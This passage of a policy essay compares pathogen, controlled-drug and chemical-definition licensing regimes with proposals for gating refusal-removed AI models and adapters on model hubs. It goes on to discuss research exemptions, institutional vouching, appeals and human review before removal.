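The closest evidence on how licences affect scientists comes from microbiology. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, used a falsified letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection, a repository that supplies microbes to laboratories. No American law stopped private individuals from acquiring plague, and staff became suspicious only when he phoned to complain about the delay and described his planned experiments. Police found the vials unopened in his car.

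Congress responded in 1996 with rules on transferring dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it extended the rules to possession and required background checks for everyone who handles the agents. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) reviewed the effects on research. Morse, a microbiologist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had co-chaired the committee that designed the original framework.

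A 2010 analysis by Dias and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* compared research papers with funding before and after 2002. It used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium not on the list, as a control. The last column here follows from their figures as Morse gives them.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
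|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Research on *Klebsiella*, which the rules did not cover, also became more expensive. Dividing the cost increases for anthrax and Ebola by the increase for *Klebsiella* leaves a 3.7-fold rise for anthrax and a 1.5-fold rise for Ebola. These are fairer, though still rough, estimates of the increase specific to the regulated agents.

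The rules may not have caused all of that. Funding for research on the regulated agents grew sharply after the 2001 attacks, and a field that receives a sudden increase in money may produce fewer papers per dollar for a while. Morse adds that the study did not account for the kind of research, the rising price of laboratory animals or the cost of animal work in high-containment laboratories. The sample was also very small, with two agents and one control.

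The yearly number of papers on both agents rose markedly, more institutions took part, and new scientists entered the field, although many did not stay. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. In interviews, most researchers said that collaboration had grown, but that restrictions on moving samples and entering laboratories had slowed it. Funding made up for much of the burden. Volunteers who make adapters have no such funding, so a similar burden might stop them altogether.

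In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that these agents should be regulated, and they rated the background check as the most effective part of the rules. In earlier surveys, about 40% said they had used research funds for security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules affected their ability to collaborate.

The law also bars some people entirely, including anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, users of illegal drugs, people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, and most nationals of countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism. An equivalent list for AI models would exclude an Iranian student in Tehran who wants to do a harmless study of how models refuse requests.

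Until 2012 the same security rules covered every select agent, whether or not anyone could easily use it as a weapon. Advisers complained that uniform rules hindered work on the less dangerous agents, and officials then put the 13 most dangerous in a stricter top tier. Critics also pointed out that many listed microbes occur in nature, where anyone with some training can isolate them. The same objection applies to adapters that people can make at home.

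The rules may also have led to the loss of material. Some scientists suggested that curators destroyed collections of microbes when the rules arrived to avoid registering. Morse is cautious about this, since some collections may have closed for lack of money, and reports that officials tried to find new homes for unwanted ones. Similarly, when a hub deletes a model, scientists can no longer download it to repeat a published experiment. A restricted archive for lawful files would preserve some of the research value.

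### Licences to study controlled drugs

American scientists need DEA approval to study drugs in Schedule I, the most restricted category, which includes heroin, LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms. GAO's *Drug Control* gives the number of active registrations. Subtracting those for psilocybin shows something the totals conceal:

| Fiscal year | All Schedule I registrations | Psilocybin | All others |
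|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 693 | 32 | 661 |
| 2019 | 820 | 47 | 773 |
| 2021 | 804 | 100 | 704 |
| 2023 (to March) | 842 | 181 | 661 |

The number of registrations rose by 21%, but psilocybin accounted for the whole increase. Scientists rushed to study it as a possible treatment for depression, so requiring a licence evidently does not prevent growth in a field with enough interest and money. Other registrations fell after 2019. The figures can't show whether paperwork, the pandemic or a shift in research interests was responsible, or how many registrations there would have been without the rules.

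When it announced a faster application process, the DEA said it had approved every researcher who submitted a valid proposal. This is only partly reassuring, because it leaves out everyone who gave up or never applied. Download statistics for a gated model would have the same gap.

GAO interviewed four organisations that sponsor psilocybin research. One, a university, said it needed a separate licence for each building in a study. Another complained that detailed requirements took up staff time without adding much protection against misuse. DEA officials replied that moving drugs between buildings is a security risk, and that the longest delays occur when applicants fail to supply documents they should already have. One of the four organisations, however, found the inventory rules quite manageable.

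Researchers told the US National Institute on Drug Abuse that even a change as small as adjusting the quantity of a drug meant registering again, Marijuana Moment reported. Barkholtz and Naviaux (2026), in *Bridging the Regulatory Chasm in Investigator‐Initiated Human Subject Cannabis Research*, blame overlapping approvals for the scarcity of rigorous human studies of cannabis, which millions of Americans buy in shops. The controls therefore impede researchers more than users. Gating refusal-removed models could have the same effect if casual users downloaded ungated copies while universities waited for permission.

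British academics reported waiting about a year for a licence, according to *Consideration of barriers to research part 2* (2023), a report by the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), which advises the government. Research grants often last three years, so a scientist who applies for a licence on the first day of a grant may lose a third of it. AI research moves faster. If the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only six or seven months, a year's wait could make a study of a particular model obsolete before it started.

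### Broad definitions and possible medicines

Listing a whole family of substances prevents people from evading controls by slightly altering a molecule, but it also covers more harmless substances. In December 2016 Britain adopted a broad definition of synthetic cannabinoids, drugs that imitate cannabis. The definition was based on chemical structure, and it unintentionally covered many compounds that do not act on the brain's cannabis receptor.

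Pharmaceutical companies keep libraries of compounds to test as possible medicines. ACMD's *Considerations of barriers to research Part 1* (2021) reports that the definition increased the number of controlled compounds in these libraries by 8.5 to 150 times. Some companies held 6,000 to 13,000 controlled compounds, usually in tiny wells from which nobody could recover a useful dose. Only three companies answered the council's questions, so the figures may not be typical.

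The government narrowed the definition in November 2019, nearly three years later. The change removed up to 60–91% of the affected compounds from control, depending on the company. By then some companies were arranging to do this research abroad. The software that identifies controlled compounds is expensive, and only one of the nine universities that responded had it. Scientists at universities without it could break the law without knowing.

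Such a rule can also stop a specific project. The article *Illegal Drugs Laws* describes a team that was developing compounds related to MDMA to treat the involuntary movements of Parkinson's disease. Shops began selling similar ones as recreational drugs, the government banned a broad group of compounds, and the team had to stop because not all its sites could afford licences. A ban on compounds related to ketamine interrupted a search for safer treatments for pain and depression.

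Congress also chose to define relatives of fentanyl by their chemical structure, and made that definition permanent in July 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) notes the criticism that such a definition includes inactive substances and omits dangerous opioids with a different structure. A hub that judged adapters by the similarity of their weights would similarly risk blocking harmless adapters and missing dangerous ones, which is another reason to judge them by function. The ACMD considered controlling cannabinoids by their effect on the receptor but found this impractical to write into law. Testing by function is more practical for a hub, which can run an adapter far more easily than a customs officer can test a compound's effect on the brain.

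### The unmeasured effects of gating

No study seems to have measured how gating changes the downloads, replication or citation of AI models and data sets, even though hubs already hold much of the necessary data. Researchers could compare a model's monthly downloads before and after its uploader turns gating on, using similar ungated models to account for the usual decline in downloads as a model ages.

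Download counts alone would not be enough to measure the effect on research. If they fell by half, the missing users might be scientists, idle visitors or automated programs that downloaded the same file every night. A better study would follow papers that cite each model and check how many other teams repeated the experiments. It would also have to count ungated copies, since people who can't get the official Llama files may use someone else's upload. The pathogen study suggests looking at who takes part as well as how much they publish, because a gate could drive away small teams without changing the number of papers.

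Until someone measures how gating affects research, claims that it is harmless or ruinous are guesses. Automatic approval probably does little harm, but a student who needs manual approval from an uploader who may never reply could have to abandon the whole project.

### The dispute over open weights

Open-weight advocates argue that open models benefit many people and that controls would mostly miss their target. Huang argues that open models let universities, start-ups and public institutions build on advanced abilities without training everything from scratch. Clement Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded from the break-in that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions, "not just a few selected ones". Both run companies that profit from open models, though their opponents often sell closed ones.

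Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told reporters that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers still have capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage". Almost 200 Silicon Valley companies opposed possible American restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, arguing in part that large companies could absorb the cost of switching but small ones could not. TechRadar reported one founder's prediction that hundreds of companies would "instantly die".

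David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. He also cited a developer who said that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 serious security bugs after American models refused. SiliconANGLE points out that this was one user's claim, not a benchmark result.

The reply is that most of these arguments are about banning whole models, and narrower controls would spare most research. Language models with their refusals removed make up less than half a percent of the models on Hugging Face. A rule covering only those models would still let start-ups, universities and Hugging Face's own security team use the original GLM-5.2. Adapters that reproduce private people's likenesses also have little scientific value. Shrenik Kothari, a financial analyst, similarly argued that companies should refine their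 access controls on hosted models instead of removing safeguards.

The reply is convincing only if the controls stay narrow. A British ban meant for drugs that imitate cannabis also covered thousands of compounds that do not. The American pathogen rules treated mild and deadly agents alike for years. Hubs also have less reason than governments to be precise, because separating harmless files from harmful ones takes staff and a blanket ban does not. Officials who promise a narrow control should therefore have to publish how many harmless files or users it affects, and correct it quickly when the number is too high.

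The argument about asymmetry is strongest where defenders and attackers use the same tool, as they do in computer security. It is weaker for sexual likeness adapters, which only a few investigators and people who build detection software need for defense.

### Exemptions for research

The obvious remedy is to exempt researchers, but lawmakers then have to define them. The ACMD compared several exemptions for British drug research, and each left somebody out:

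| Proposed exemption | Who or what it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Universities and hospitals | Companies |
| Clinical studies that health regulators have approved | Laboratory work before human trials |
| "Approved research organisations" | Anyone outside a definition that is hard to write |
| Samples of synthetic cannabinoids up to 100 milligrams | Later development, which needs larger amounts |

The government had already called a broad definition of a research organisation impractical. In July 2025 it accepted in principle the exemption for universities and hospitals, "subject to operational feasibility", according to the Cannabis Industry Council's *Government announces research changes*. Drug Science, a British research charity, noted that imports, exports and the pharmaceutical industry would still need licences. In April 2026, more than two years after the ACMD's report, a minister told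 Parliament that officials were still developing the policy (Parallel Parliament, *Drugs*, 2026).

The American fentanyl law created a faster route for all Schedule I research. A scientist who already holds a suitable registration can start within 30 days of notifying the DEA, and one registration can cover several sites that an institution runs in the same city or county. But the faster notice procedure applies only if one of two federal departments funds the work or the FDA has cleared it for human trials, so most privately funded laboratory research doesn't qualify.

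Even eligible scientists struggled to use the new route. SSDP, a student group that opposed the law's ban but supported its research provisions, reported in *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* (2026) that a year after the law passed, the government had not published the interim rules due in January 2026. The group said its members had tried to use the new process and received no help. In both countries, the restrictions took effect long before the exemptions worked.

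A hub could offer an exemption much faster, for instance by accepting university email addresses. That would help many academics but leave out novelists, companies' security and moderation teams, and independent researchers such as Paul.

### Access through approved institutions

Institutions could also vouch for their staff, as they do for access to genetic data in dbGaP. The hub would then deal with one office at each institution instead of hundreds of people it doesn't know. Britain's planned authorisations for testing abuse-image generators follow a similar logic.

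Limiting access to approved users suits material that few people need, but it favours established organisations. A large university has an office to complete the forms, while a small college or volunteer group may not. Scientists in poorer countries may belong to institutions that the model hub's staff have never heard of. Chemical and pathogen licences also tie people to particular premises, which makes little sense for researchers who work together online from several countries.

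A hub could also admit individuals who have references from two established researchers, or let them work in a sandbox. References favour people with contacts, and sandboxes rule out some experiments, but offering both would exclude fewer people than offering only one.

### Appeals and review before removal

Appeals correct mistakes only for the people who file them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to give reasons when they remove content. Larger platforms must also give users at least six months to complain free of charge, and may not let software alone decide complaints. Small companies are exempt from the complaints duty, so users of volunteer hubs may have no formal appeal. A scientist who relied on a deleted adapter but did not upload it probably has none either.

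Many uploaders will not complain. They may have abandoned their accounts, or not care enough about a free file to argue over it. Suppose the hub in the first example deletes all 2,440 flagged adapters, and one in ten of the wrongly flagged uploaders appeals and wins. The hub restores 199 adapters and never learns about the other 1,791 mistakes. It could then report that 8% of its removals were wrong, when the real figure was 82%. To estimate the true error rate, it should have people check a random sample of all removals, including those nobody appealed.

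Human review before removal avoids most of these errors. At ten minutes a file, one person would need about 407 hours to review the 2,440 flags, or ten weeks of full-time work. The 450 harmful adapters would stay online until the reviewer reached them. Celebrity adapters on Civitai averaged about 17 downloads a month each, and at that rate people would download the harmful ones roughly 9,000 times before they were removed. Ten reviewers would finish in a week and cut those downloads to about 900.

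The hub could instead hide flagged files until someone reviews them. This would prevent the downloads, but it would also take 1,990 harmless adapters offline, for five weeks on average with one reviewer. The better choice depends on the suspected harm. If a file appears to make sexual images of a private person, a few days offline is a small burden on the uploader even if the flag is wrong. The teacher's chemistry adapter can stay up during the review, since the class may need it on Monday and a short delay in removing it would add little danger.
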